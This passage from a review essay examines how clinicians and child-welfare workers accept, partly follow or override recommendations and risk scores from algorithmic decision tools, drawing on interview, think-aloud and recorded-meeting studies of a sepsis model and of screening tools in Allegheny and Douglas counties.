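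In the other scenarios, too, people defended this choice by its results. One said that the algorithm would at least be correct for everyone else, and another thought it better to favour one group than to marginalise it. The wording probably made the choice easier to accept, because Bosri and colleagues deliberately described the bias as "favoring" brunettes. They acknowledge that other wordings might have produced different answers. Fewer people might have accepted the same rates if they had read that blondes pay more than brunettes with the same risk of default.

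One way to tell the two kinds of reason apart is to ask whether someone would still want a new decision-maker if the result stayed the same. Suppose the shop owner asks for a human review, and a loan officer listens to his story but still refuses the loan. He mainly wanted a hearing if this satisfies him, but he probably cared more about the loan if he asks for another officer. A bank could satisfy many people who want a hearing by sending more applications to its officers. That would do little for self-employed clients who object to paying extra for an irregular income, because the officers would still have to apply the same rule.

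## What clinicians say in interviews and while deciding

Hospital doctors can examine their patients and must answer for the treatment. Few people in the experiments and surveys had similar knowledge or responsibility, so clinicians should have more to say about missing context and blame. Researchers have collected clinicians' reasons mainly through interviews and think-aloud sessions. In interviews, clinicians describe how they use a system, or would use one, without having a decision to make at the time. In think-aloud sessions, they voice their thoughts while choosing a treatment for a particular patient, usually one from old hospital records. Interviews tend to produce general rules, such as always making one's own assessment first. Think-aloud sessions show whether and how clinicians follow such rules when choosing a dose.

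### Responsibility and the final say

*Nothing works without the doctor* (Samhammer, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 14 physicians who care for kidney-transplant patients. The physicians had just tested an AI tool that estimated a patient's risk of rejecting or losing the kidney within 90 days, though it had not made their predictions more accurate. They expected the treating physician to remain responsible for any decision the tool contributed to. Some feared that otherwise nobody would answer for it, and some associated giving up responsibility with losing authority. They also expected that they would still have to explain the treatment to the patient, who might not trust a doctor who offered only a computer's figures.

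Physicians can also welcome a tool's support because they are responsible for the decision. One idea in the interviews was that a tool could lighten this burden by giving them another justification for what they decide. A physician who thinks this way has a reason to accept a recommendation, but that reason has little to do with whether the recommendation is right.

Staff in an English hospital trust disagreed about who should answer for mistakes. Nouis (2025) and two co-authors held interviews and focus groups with 40 people, 28 of them clinicians. Of the 40, 28 thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patients' outcomes and 23 thought developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 held both views. One doctor said, "I'm the one signing the treatment orders", but wondered how much developers should be blamed for bad advice. Another worried that patients would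 blame the doctor if an AI reading of a chest X-ray led to needless invasive tests. An administrator described logging whether staff followed each recommendation, and investigating both the system and its users when errors recurred. Staff who know about such a log may fear blame for overriding the system as well as for accepting its advice.

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care clinicians in Atlanta and interviewed 11. A nurse practitioner said users should be able to override any tool meant to support them. An emergency physician described the right attitude as "trust, but verify". The interviewees also compared mock alerts that suggested changing a patient's intravenous fluid, and 10 of the 11 preferred the version that let them opt in to the change over the one that made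 them opt out. The two versions also differed in wording, which could explain some of the preference.

Responsibility is prominent in these interviews partly because the interviewers asked about it. Samhammer and colleagues' interview guide included direct questions about it, and so did Nouis's. Physicians asked only how they had used the kidney tool might have said less about responsibility.

### A check on a judgement already made

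Many of the physicians who tested the kidney tool preferred to complete their own assessment before looking at its estimate. One did so to avoid becoming "lazy in thinking", and accepted that it meant more work. Another started from the tool's estimate, found that the patient's records usually confirmed it, and saved time. Several worried that younger colleagues who relied on AI would never develop clinical instinct.

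The emergency physician in Atlanta wanted AI to "reinforce what I already thought, or help me think in a new way". The interviews in Samhammer and colleagues suggest that the second use is harder to achieve. Physicians distrusted the tool less when it agreed with them. When it disagreed, most questioned their own assessment, but some quickly returned to it if they could not understand why the tool's differed. One said, "if I found it completely absurd, then I simply ignored it." This limits the tool's value as a safety check, because if a physician has made a serious mistake, a correct estimate will be far from the physician's own and may look absurd.

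An explanation might help in such a case, but explanations can conflict too. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses the records of two patients whose deterioration a system had correctly predicted. Each alert came with two lists of the three main factors behind it, one from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first list began with the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the second left it out. For the other, both lists included the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

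The conflict did not trouble participants much. Twelve of the 14 saw an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, and as something to weigh with everything else they knew. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, including a senior nurse who would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". Three pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same decision. Twelve also said they trusted a system more when it fitted their own thinking.

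Participants might have been less relaxed if one of the alerts had been false. At the bedside, nobody knows in advance which alerts are correct, and a strange explanation may be the only visible sign of a mistake. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter less as clinicians get used to a tool. But they interviewed each person once, and the decision-support tools participants had used before were not based on AI, so this conclusion depends on clinicians' predictions about themselves.

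### Thinking aloud about sepsis

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) had 24 intensive-care clinicians think aloud while treating four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior doctors on the unit. Sepsis often causes dangerously low blood pressure, which clinicians treat with intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors. Clinicians differ widely over how much of each to give and when. A patient's outcome doesn't reliably show whether the treatment decisions were good, so the researchers had no list of correct answers.

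The recommendations came from a working version of a well-known model, the AI Clinician, which the researchers trained on the records of 18,143 patients. The model assigns a patient's current condition to one of 750 states. It then recommends whichever of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses has the highest estimated value in that state, based on which patients survived. The participants knew it only as "Sepsis-AI". They saw the patients in random order but the displays in a fixed order:

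- **No AI:** the patient's history, vital signs, test results and earlier treatments.
- **Text only:** the same information with a written recommendation.
- **Feature explanation:** the recommendation with a chart of the five measurements that contributed most to the model's classification of the patient.
- **Alternative treatments:** the recommendation with a chart of five treatments, ranked by the model's score and coloured by how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients.

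For each patient, participants chose whether to increase, reduce or maintain fluids and vasopressors. They also rated their confidence, the difficulty of the case and the usefulness of any AI recommendation.

Sivaraman and colleagues read the transcripts and wrote 23 codes for what participants did with the recommendations and why. Two coders applied the codes to every case and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers then grouped participants with similar codes and found four patterns of behaviour.

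| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with recommendations | Decisions visibly influenced by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision themselves | 0 of 21 |
| Negotiate | 12 | Chose which parts to follow, change or delay | 18 of 36 |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed the AI or decided alone | 3 of 9 |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation | 6 of 6 |

The seven who ignored the AI were usually confident before they considered its advice. One said of a young patient without heart problems, "So fluids would be the first thing I do for her, for sure." The AI still affected some of them. One physician kept to the original plan but thought harder than usual about starting vasopressors, and another felt better about a decision because the AI agreed.

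The three in the "consider" group let the AI make decisions they were unsure about. One let it decide for a patient with mixed signs, then rejected its vasopressor dose for another patient, saying, "Yeah, I don't think so." The two who relied on the AI tended to stress that it was based on objective data.

These patterns come from three decisions per person, each made with a different display, so a clinician who ignored the AI in this study might negotiate with it on another occasion. The patterns also give little support to the idea that it is junior staff who depend on AI. Both clinicians in the "rely" group were attending physicians, and two of the seven who ignored the AI were not. These numbers are very small, but the interviewees who worried about younger colleagues were mostly predicting how those colleagues would behave.

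### Following part of a recommendation

One attending physician received a recommendation to give fluids and a small dose of norepinephrine, a vasopressor, at the same time. The physician didn't "necessarily disagree" with the norepinephrine but wanted to start with fluids and add the drug only if the patient hadn't responded within a couple of hours.

The physician increased the fluids but left the vasopressors alone, so this is a disagreement if only full matches count, and agreement on one of two treatments under a looser count. But the AI plans in four-hour steps. If the fluids failed, the patient would receive both treatments within the four hours the recommendation covered, and the physician would have followed all of it in a different order. A form that offered only "accept" and "override" could not record the decision to try fluids first.

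Clinicians also accepted the AI's recommendation for one treatment but changed the other in their final decision. One decided to follow a recommendation to start vasopressors, then rechecked the record, saw that the patient had received no fluids, and added some. The 12 negotiators agreed with the AI about either fluids or vasopressors, but not both, in 14 of the 36 decisions they made with it.

Others judged the treatment and the dose separately. One physician was happy to let the AI set the amount of fluid if its overall plan matched their own, because it was "one less decision that I have to tax myself or burden myself with". More often, clinicians rejected the dose. The model's dose levels are based on how common each dose was in past records, and because most four-hour periods in those records involved little fluid, even the higher levels were low. A physician compared one recommended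 dose, 75 millilitres over four hours, to "sprinkling water on her".

Clinicians were more willing to follow unexpected advice when the patient looked stable. One clinician would have tried fluids but accepted the advice to give vasopressors, saying, "I think it's a coin toss anyway."

Negotiators rated the usefulness of the recommendations 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.8 among everyone else. Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians saw several reasonable options and could override parts of the advice for reasons specific to the patient. But negotiation carries a risk because the model scores combinations of doses. A clinician who accepts the fluid recommendation but rejects the vasopressor one gives a treatment that the model did not rank first and that the clinician might not have chosen alone.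 The researchers acknowledge that the effect on patients is unknown.

### Useful explanations, much the same agreement

Participants rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on the seven-point scale with the feature explanation than with text alone, and said it increased their confidence more. Yet they fully agreed with its recommendations about 42% of the time, whichever display they saw. When they weren't shown the recommendation, their decisions still matched it 33% of the time. With 24 decisions per display, the difference between 42% and 33% is about two decisions, which could easily be due to chance.

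Participants saw the three AI displays in a fixed order, with the text-only one first, so they may have rated the later ones more useful partly because they had become used to the system.

The agreement rate could stay steady even though explanations affected decisions, because they persuaded some clinicians and put off others. One physician wanted to restart vasopressors but gave fluids, as the AI recommended, after seeing from the chart of alternatives that few clinicians had restarted them. Another rejected a recommendation after the feature explanation cited a low blood urea nitrogen, because the physician could not see why that result should favour fluids over vasopressors.

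The choice of cases also affected the agreement rate. The researchers picked moments when the AI's recommendation differed substantially from what clinicians had most often done for patients in the same state, because they wanted to see what happened when its advice conflicted with people's judgement. Clinicians might agree with the same model much more often on an ordinary day, so the 42% is a poor guide to how often they would accept its recommendations on a ward.

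The AI may have led some participants to depart from the usual treatment but not to follow its recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues compared each decision with the one that most attending physicians made without AI. Participants matched this majority choice 63% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 36 decisions with AI that departed from the majority choice, only six fully matched the AI's recommendation. That number is less surprising given that, for two of the four patients, the AI recommended the same changes that the majority chose, so any decision that departed from one also departed from the other.

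In this study, whether a decision matched the AI's advice was therefore a poor guide to whether the AI had influenced it. The AI visibly influenced 27 of the 72 decisions made with it, and about 30 fully matched its advice, but the two sets differed. For example, the physician who postponed the norepinephrine took the advice seriously but made a decision that didn't match it.

### Reasons that fit the patient

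Clinicians gave much more specific reasons with a patient's record in front of them than in the interviews. Eleven of the 24 said they would want to examine the patient next, for example by raising the legs to see whether blood pressure improved, or by using ultrasound. The algorithm lacked this information, but so did the clinicians, who had only the record. One clinician thought it unfair to expect an algorithm to match a decision based on better information from the bedside.

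Eight physicians expected the AI to follow treatment guidelines, which generally put fluids before vasopressors. When it recommended vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low, one physician said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." Five compared it with their own practice. One of these would not find a recommendation useful if it differed from what they would do. Another physician would be convinced by evidence that the AI agreed with the physician's past decisions 95% of the time. Such an AI could save work, but it would repeat most of the physician's mistakes.

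None of the four themes that Sivaraman and colleagues drew from participants' comments concerns blame. The sessions took place on Zoom and used the cases of patients who had left hospital long before, so participants would not have to account for the treatment. Clinicians who raise responsibility in interviews may be thinking of lawsuits and angry relatives, which participants did not face in this study.

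### Smaller cues in place of a verdict

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested treatment recommendations, which give clinicians a finished plan, alongside smaller pieces of information, such as an unusual feature of the case, the risk under a particular plan, or how often other clinicians had chosen that plan. They built eight of these "reasoning cues" from the records of similar patients and combined them into seven displays, one of which was a conventional recommendation. They first observed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds, then had 25 fellows (doctors in advanced specialist training) think aloud about four complicated sepsis cases, three with different AI displays and one without AI.

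This time the researchers coded each hypothesis, doubt and plan separately, instead of sorting people into groups as the 2023 study had, so they could follow an idea from its first mention to the final decision. They identified 11 patterns of influence. The most common form of agreement was confirmation, which made fellows more confident. In "adaptation", fellows changed a plan to suit their own practice, as the negotiators had. One fellow agreed that a patient might need a second vasopressor but wanted to see first whether fluids worked. A clinician on one of the observed teams gave the reason for such delays: "response to treatment is diagnostic information." Clinicians may therefore accept part of a recommendation to find out whether the rest is right.

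The clearest example of influence involved a man in his seventies who needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid. Every AI display for him mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Of the 19 fellows who saw one of these displays, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine of the 12 gave them. Of the six fellows without AI, one considered them. If the displays had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. One fellow said that diuretics would not necessarily have come to mind unless the patient's breathing got worse.

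That fellow then justified the diuretics by citing the patient's excess fluid and worsening breathing. These are good medical reasons, and a written note might have listed only them, much like the programmers' reasons in the code-review experiment.

Fellows could also benefit from advice they rejected. One display indicated that a woman with failing kidneys would do best without fluids or vasopressors. A fellow disagreed, began to consider why she needed vasopressors, and arrived at a possible diagnosis of hepatorenal syndrome, in which liver disease damages the kidneys. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "justified rejection". The fellow disagreed before thinking of the diagnosis, but someone who asked about the case a day later would probably have heard that the diagnosis was the reason for rejecting the advice.

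Outright acceptance was less common. All six fellows who saw a recommendation to withdraw the man's second vasopressor accepted it, but most of the fellows who did not see it had the same idea. Fellows rarely accepted information that contradicted their first assessment, and only after it had led them to a new explanation of the patient's condition.

Some clinicians were more interested in AI when guidelines left room for judgement, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw a treatment. For routine steps, they wanted it only to confirm that they were following the guidelines. Given an imagined sepsis case, five of the clinicians interviewed in Atlanta were likewise more open to AI for choosing a vasopressor than for the first dose of fluids. Yet in the survey there, 75% of respondents said they would trust AI for a stable patient and only 44% for a critically ill one. These findings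 could both be true if clinicians want more help with difficult decisions but also fear bad advice more when a patient is very sick, and a survey question about trust cannot separate that wish for help from that fear.

### What thinking aloud adds and what it may distort

The interviewees described accepting AI advice, questioning it or setting it aside, but said little about following only part of it. They may do this regularly without thinking of it as a distinct response. A physician who gives the fluids now and the vasopressor later could sincerely report having "used my own judgement" or "followed the AI". The recorded session shows what the physician planned to do.

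Sessions can also show when clinicians say nothing about a recommendation. The clinicians who ignored the AI made 21 decisions, and in three of them they never mentioned the recommendation, although it was clearly displayed and they knew it was there. This is hard to discover in an interview, because asking people how they used a recommendation prompts them to talk about it. Those clinicians may have dismissed the advice at a glance, or it may have reassured them so quickly that they had nothing to say.

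Thinking aloud may change how people decide. Clinicians who have to keep talking may consider more options than they would on a busy night, or come up with a reason for a choice they would normally make on instinct. In the 2026 sessions, Sivaraman and colleagues asked fellows to explain their thinking as if trainees were shadowing them. Hospital doctors are used to doing this, but people tend to make their reasoning sound tidier than it was when they teach. The fellows also made most of their first assessments automatically as they read the data, and they could not describe thinking they did not notice. Neither study had a group that decided in silence, which would have shown whether talking changed the decisions.

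Both studies also ended once the decision was made. On a ward, the physician who held off on norepinephrine would have checked on the patient again within a couple of hours and either started the drug or found that the fluids had been enough.

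## Observing child-welfare workers who use risk scores

Researchers have watched child-welfare workers make decisions about families whose cases were still open, whereas the clinicians who thought aloud were working on old cases. The work starts when a teacher, relative or neighbour tells a hotline that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. The agency then either screens the report in, which means investigating it, or screens it out and takes no further action. A needless investigation can frighten a family and take up a caseworker's time, while wrongly screening out a report may leave a child in danger.

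Some American counties give child-welfare workers a score from 1 to 20 when a caller alleges that a child is being mistreated. A statistical model uses government records to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years, not whether the allegation is true. A score of 13 comes with no recommendation, so workers can accept or override it only loosely, by deciding in line with it or against it. A county's rules can attach a recommendation to investigate to the highest scores.

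### Shadowing hotline staff in Allegheny County

The best-known of these tools is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. A call screener takes the call, looks up the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then makes the final decision. However, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), state law requires the county to investigate one class of reports, which makes up about 18% of the total.

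In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing the county's hotline staff over two visits within two weeks. The researchers watched nine call screeners and two supervisors at work, then interviewed all of them and two more supervisors. Acting as apprentices, they asked workers to think aloud about their decisions and saved their questions for when nobody was on the phone.

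The researchers observed 32 calls, but only seven led to a recommendation made with the tool. They also watched two supervisors make another 14 decisions in an hour and a half. Because they observed only 21 decisions, much of the evidence comes from what workers said about the tool in general or about cases they remembered.

Two or three researchers coded each worker's material, and at least one of them had observed or interviewed that worker. They grouped the 1,529 codes into progressively broader themes, ending with four influences on how far workers relied on the score: context that the tool lacked, workers' beliefs about what the tool could do, pressure from the organisation, and a mismatch between the tool's goal and the workers' own.

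### Missing context and guesses about the tool

In one case, someone had wrongly included the child's father in the tool's inputs, and the high score seemed to come mainly from his records. The call screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Workers found no other sign of immediate danger and overrode the score. They could also decide to investigate a report with a low score because the tool lacked context. In another case, the caller's allegations concerned a relative visiting the child, and the tool had no information about the visit.

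Workers got much of this context by phone, and they considered who was calling and why. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and earlier reports tend to raise the score. In a companion study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 12 of the same workers about possible changes to the tool. One complained that such "retaliation reports" would eventually produce a very high score whatever they contained. The tool included the allegation only through broad categories such as neglect or a caregiver's substance abuse, and screeners could not enter a suspicion that the caller was trying to win a custody battle.

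The county told workers little about how the model worked because the model's designers feared that workers would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Workers tried to figure it out by betting on what a score would be, and sometimes by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They correctly believed that earlier reports raised the score. They also believed that adding people to a report raised it, which was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered it. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect, then saw the score rise after new allegations were added to an existing case.

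These beliefs affected how workers treated individual scores. One supervisor thought a high score was clearly wrong because the only complaint was that a teenager was skipping school, and attributed the score to the family's records with other services. Another worker, who believed that the allegation categories affected the score, was cautious about selecting them to avoid raising it unfairly. A supervisor distrusted the tool more generally after seeing a score drop from 14 to 7 on a second run with no apparent change in the inputs.

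A worker who says that a score is "only high because of old reports" is claiming both that the family's reports are old and that the model scored the family high because of them. The worker can usually check only the claim about the family.

### The cost of overriding a high score

If a report scores 18 or more, a supervisor who wants to screen it out has to go through an override process and explain the decision in writing. The tool's designers meant this step to make people stop and think. Workers found it tedious and doubted that it was useful. Some got no reply to what they wrote, and others got replies explaining why the score was right. A few gave up offering feedback. Kawakami and colleagues report that, to avoid this work, workers may sometimes have accepted a high score they disagreed with.

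Workers also knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode these high scores. Nobody had told them of a limit, but in some months they felt they had crossed one. A supervisor explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool." Several workers said they sometimes agreed with the score against their own judgement, out of a fear of blame that they traced to these meetings.

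The researchers also saw a decision that fits this account. One call screener had said that the score had never changed her recommendation. She then decided to screen out a report, saw a high score and recommended an investigation instead, saying, "I have to recommend it." The score was below the level at which the rule applied. This was only one decision, but it suggests that workers may feel bound by high scores even when the rule doesn't apply.

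Supervisors also faced pressure from the caseworkers who carried out the investigations and complained about pointless ones. The caseworkers couldn't see the score, so a supervisor couldn't easily explain why she had sent them. One supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13 partly to spare them the work.

The study cannot show how often pressure changed a decision. In its later account, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the department says supervisors "regularly" override the default decisions. Both accounts could be accurate, because supervisors may override often but less than they would like. The 2023 evaluation found that the overall chance of an investigation rose by only two percentage points after the tool and related policies took effect, but it also found notable changes that depended on a family's risk. The small overall rise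 could therefore hide larger effects on high-scoring reports.

### Safety now or removal within two years

Workers usually wanted to know whether a child was safe now or would be over the next few weeks, but the tool predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. A call screener in the companion study said she thought about whether a child would come to harm, not whether the county would remove the child. Another pointed out that a parent's contact with mental health services could count as a sign of risk even if the parent was keeping up with treatment, which is good for the child.

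One screener objected that recommending an investigation because of a high score might help bring about the outcome the score predicted, a child's removal. Only the agency can remove children, so she reasoned that its involvement with a family makes removal more likely.

The county's designers chose the two-year period to make workers look beyond the immediate allegation. Some workers objected that this wasn't their job. Others were willing to consider long-term risk but didn't know how. They had no guidance on whether future risk alone justified an investigation when, for example, a child seemed safe at the time but the score was 17.

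One target of the tool's first version was whether someone would report a child again after the county had screened out an earlier report. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), which describes the second version, acknowledges that this prediction was less strongly linked to serious abuse and neglect. The second version came into use in December 2018 with a changed target, according to the department's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). A more accurate prediction of removal would not have satisfied workers who objected to predicting removal.

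### When workers welcomed a score

All four supervisors and four of the nine call screeners said the score helped them when they were unsure or, in one case, short of time. One supervisor described having doubts about a report, running the tool, getting a high score and then feeling certain that someone should investigate. The score did not confirm the supervisor's judgement in this case, because the supervisor had not yet reached one.

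One screener used the score to check her own prejudices. When a caller complained about a dirty house, she couldn't always tell whether she was worried about the child or disapproved of how the family lived, so she gave the score more weight. Another screener thought decisions had become a little more consistent since the tool was introduced. Even workers who criticised the tool could therefore have good reasons to follow it on a particular report.

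Workers found scores between about 10 and 14 much less helpful and generally disregarded them. One described supervisors swearing about "yellow reports", named after the colour of that part of the scale. Workers wanted to know what had produced such a score, because a high risk in one area and a low risk in another might call for a different response from moderate risks in every area.

### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

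In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied what workers said while making decisions. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to discuss new reports and agree on which to investigate. The county filmed 52 of these meetings soon after it introduced a risk-scoring tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide. Researchers could transcribe 41 of the meetings word for word, covering 207 reports. As part of a larger trial, the county had randomly chosen which teams could see the scores.

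The teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report. They read the family's history, then the new allegation, and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the score looked it up after this discussion and were supposed to consider it in their final decision. Because a team had usually said what it thought by then, a reader of the transcript can see whether the score changed the team's opinion.

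Eiermann and colleagues developed their codes while reading and grouped caseworkers' remarks into themes. They did the whole qualitative analysis twice, independently, and used written memos to resolve disagreements. They could tell speakers apart within a meeting, partly by their clothes, but couldn't match them across meetings. A few talkative sceptics could therefore account for many of the criticisms.

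When a score matched the team's view, caseworkers said something like "makes sense" and moved on. The researchers found no instance of anyone questioning such a score, so the teams looked for faults in the tool only when its score differed from their view.

Caseworkers had little use for scores in the middle of the scale. One team that couldn't decide about a complicated report looked up the score, but it was 8 and didn't help them. A caseworker in another discussion called 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the predicted rate of removal for each score, but caseworkers discussed only the score. A child with a score below 9 had less than a 5% predicted chance of removal within two years, so 8 meant a low risk rather than an even chance. Even a child with a score of 20 had only a 35% chance.

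### Explaining away a score that disagreed

Caseworkers talked most about the tool when its score surprised them. They usually kept their decision and suggested what was wrong with the score. Eiermann and colleagues sorted these suggestions into three kinds:

- **Too much weight on history.** One team screened out a report with a score of 19, saying that the family's earlier problems were in the past and that the agency had already investigated them.
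- **Too much weight on particular risks.** When parents had a history of drinking but had recently stopped, caseworkers blamed a high score on the alcohol.
- **Missing context.** A team thought one score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was staying overnight with a step-parent.

Some of these explanations were based on mistaken beliefs about the tool. The tool did not use parents' criminal records, but one caseworker thought a score was probably low because the only item in the family's history was a drunk-driving charge. The team had those records and seems to have assumed that the tool had them too. Caseworkers had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

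Many of these remarks also explain the score rather than the decision. A worker who says "Probably because of the alcohol" is guessing why the score is high. The team had already given its reasons for screening out the report when it discussed whether the child was in danger. A researcher who coded only what people said after seeing the score could mistake a guess about the model for the reason they overrode it.

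A high score changed a decision in only two cases. In the first, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker reconsidered the child's cuts, which might or might not have come from scratching. In the second, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the agency already had an open case on the child. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker was no longer comfortable with the plan. The team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed combining the two reports.

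The score seems to have made both teams less willing to dismiss a doubt they already had, though it gave neither team a new fact about the incident. Both changes were towards more scrutiny, as one would expect if caseworkers feared missing a child in danger more than investigating unnecessarily. The paper doesn't report how many of the 207 reports a team discussed with a score, so we can't calculate a rate from the two changes.

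Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to investigate reports with higher scores, and found no significant association (a logistic regression coefficient of −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04). They take this as further evidence that the scores rarely changed decisions, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the estimate is imprecise. By a rough calculation, the odds of an investigation could be anywhere from 60% lower to 80% higher when the score is ten points higher.

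Teams that never looked at the score would still tend to investigate high-scoring reports if the score measured what they were assessing. If there really was no association between scores and decisions to investigate, the most likely explanation is that the score measured something different. That would fit the goal mismatch that workers in Allegheny County described, although the paper doesn't report anyone in Douglas County describing such a mismatch.

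Caseworkers looked up the scores as instructed and made a game of guessing them. The researchers found no principled resistance to the tool, and caseworkers did not treat it as a threat to their authority. But one said that a surprising score "doesn't really actually change my mind". People can evidently ignore most of a tool's output without objecting to having the tool.

### Support and workarounds in Wisconsin

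Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, studied an agency in Wisconsin that takes over after an investigation has confirmed abuse or neglect. Saxena observed 80 team meetings over two years, and the researchers interviewed 20 staff. The study shows what happens when workers can change a system's inputs and what kind of support they value, although the two tools it focused on do not score hotline reports.

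The first tool, CANS, uses 104 items about a child's needs and strengths to recommend mental health services and a level of foster care. It also sets how much the state pays the foster parents. Workers said it missed the causes of a child's behaviour. One described a child who became severely depressed every year around the holidays. The assessment covered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the child's scores in advance to reflect the care the child would need.

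Workers also raised scores to get foster parents more money, sometimes under pressure from them and sometimes to stop a placement from breaking down. Payments fell as a child's behaviour improved, which several staff thought punished good care. When a recommended placement wasn't available, workers changed the answers until the tool recommended an available one. The agency's records would then show that they had accepted the recommendation, although in effect they had overridden it before it appeared. The Allegheny worker who was lenient with the allegation categories may also have done this on a smaller scale. A programme director defended the practice, saying that staff have to interpret every policy to make it work for families.

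Staff were much more positive about the second tool, 7ei, which the agency had developed itself. Teams use it to discuss and score seven aspects of a child's situation, such as relationships and reactions to trauma, and to track changes in them. The agency trained its staff in the ideas behind the tool, gave them access to specialist advice and set aside time for meetings with experienced colleagues. Only one member of each team had to learn the scoring rules, so the others could concentrate on the child. A supervisor said she got the most out of the conversations, which suggests the meetings may have mattered as much as the tool.

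Saxena and Guha attribute the tool's acceptance partly to this investment. Their comparison can't separate the effect of the support from that of the tool's design, because 7ei also left decisions to the team and had no payments attached to it. Eight of the 20 people they interviewed were supervisors and only two were case managers, who work directly with families and might have found the meetings more of a burden. Even with the support, staff said 7ei was little help when lawyers or a court opposed returning a child to parents who had done everything asked of them.

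### Why pressure appeared in one county and not the other

Workers in both Allegheny and Douglas counties said that the score lacked context and gave too much weight to a family's history, and both groups disregarded scores in the middle range. The agreement is more convincing because nobody had asked the Douglas caseworkers about any of this. They brought up missing context while doing their work, so it can't be only an answer that interviewers encourage.

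The two sites differed most in how much pressure workers felt to follow the scores. Several Allegheny workers described accepting scores against their judgement. The only similar remark reported from Douglas County was one team's worry that a supervisor might reverse its decision because of the score. Several differences between the sites could explain this.

| | Allegheny County | Douglas County |
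|---|---|---|
| Time since the tool's introduction | About five years | Recent |
| Who decides | A supervisor, after a screener's recommendation | A team, by consensus |
| What a very high score requires | An investigation, or a written override | No particular action |
| Checks on disagreement | Monthly meetings about overrides | A possible second review by a supervisor |
| How researchers heard the reasons | Observation and private interviews | Recorded meetings among colleagues |

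How long workers have used a tool probably affects how much they disagree with it. Allegheny workers said they had grown used to the tool and now disagreed with it less, partly because they had stopped believing that their feedback would improve it. The Douglas caseworkers hadn't used their tool long enough to become discouraged in this way.

The method also affects which complaints a study picks up. Some remarks were so sensitive that Kawakami and colleagues removed even the speakers' code numbers. A caseworker is much less likely to complain about management in front of colleagues, on a recording that management has arranged, so the Douglas transcripts would probably have contained few complaints about pressure even if many people felt it.

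If Douglas County caseworkers had felt obliged to follow high scores without saying so, more teams would have changed their minds after seeing one, whatever reason they gave. The researchers found only two that did. The most likely explanation is therefore that the counties had different rules. Douglas County had told its teams that the score did not require any particular action, while Allegheny County made the highest scores harder to override and tracked who overrode them. Filming team meetings in a county with a mandatory override form would test this well.

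In Wisconsin, the pressure came mainly from a shortage of foster homes and from the payments tied to the scores. Even if an agency stopped monitoring overrides, its staff could still feel unable to enter honest answers.

### What recorded talk catches and what it misses

The Allegheny screener who said that the score had never changed her recommendation may have believed this, and an interviewer would have had no reason to doubt her, but observers saw her change her recommendation. In Douglas County, the transcripts show that two teams decided to screen out a report, then reconsidered after seeing a high score. If asked a month later, the same caseworkers might have remembered only that the allegations were worrying.

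Recordings also include routine reports, including those where a low score matched the team's view and the team moved on. Interviewers are less likely to hear about these because people tend to remember striking cases, such as the father in jail, but routine cases may make up much of a tool's everyday use.

Caseworkers knew about the cameras, and one said "this is why they're watching us." They may have consulted the score more dutifully than usual, although they didn't know what the researchers wanted to find out. Teams with access to the tool also knew that a score was coming, so they might have discussed a family's history differently from the start. That influence would not appear as a changed decision.

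Workers in a meeting are also speaking to their colleagues, so they have to be quick and say things the others will accept. In a team that decides by consensus, someone may keep a doubt to themselves to avoid holding everyone up. If a caseworker privately thought that a family with a score of 19 needed a visit, but said nothing because the others had already agreed, the caseworker would appear in the transcript to have dismissed the score.

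## Reasons recorded when staff override a system

Organisations that want a reason for every override usually use a form, because filming meetings is practical for only a few weeks. Staff fill it in as they override a recommendation, so they don't have to remember their reasons later. The forms can produce millions of entries, but most are a single click by someone who wants to get on with the next task.

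### What the forms require

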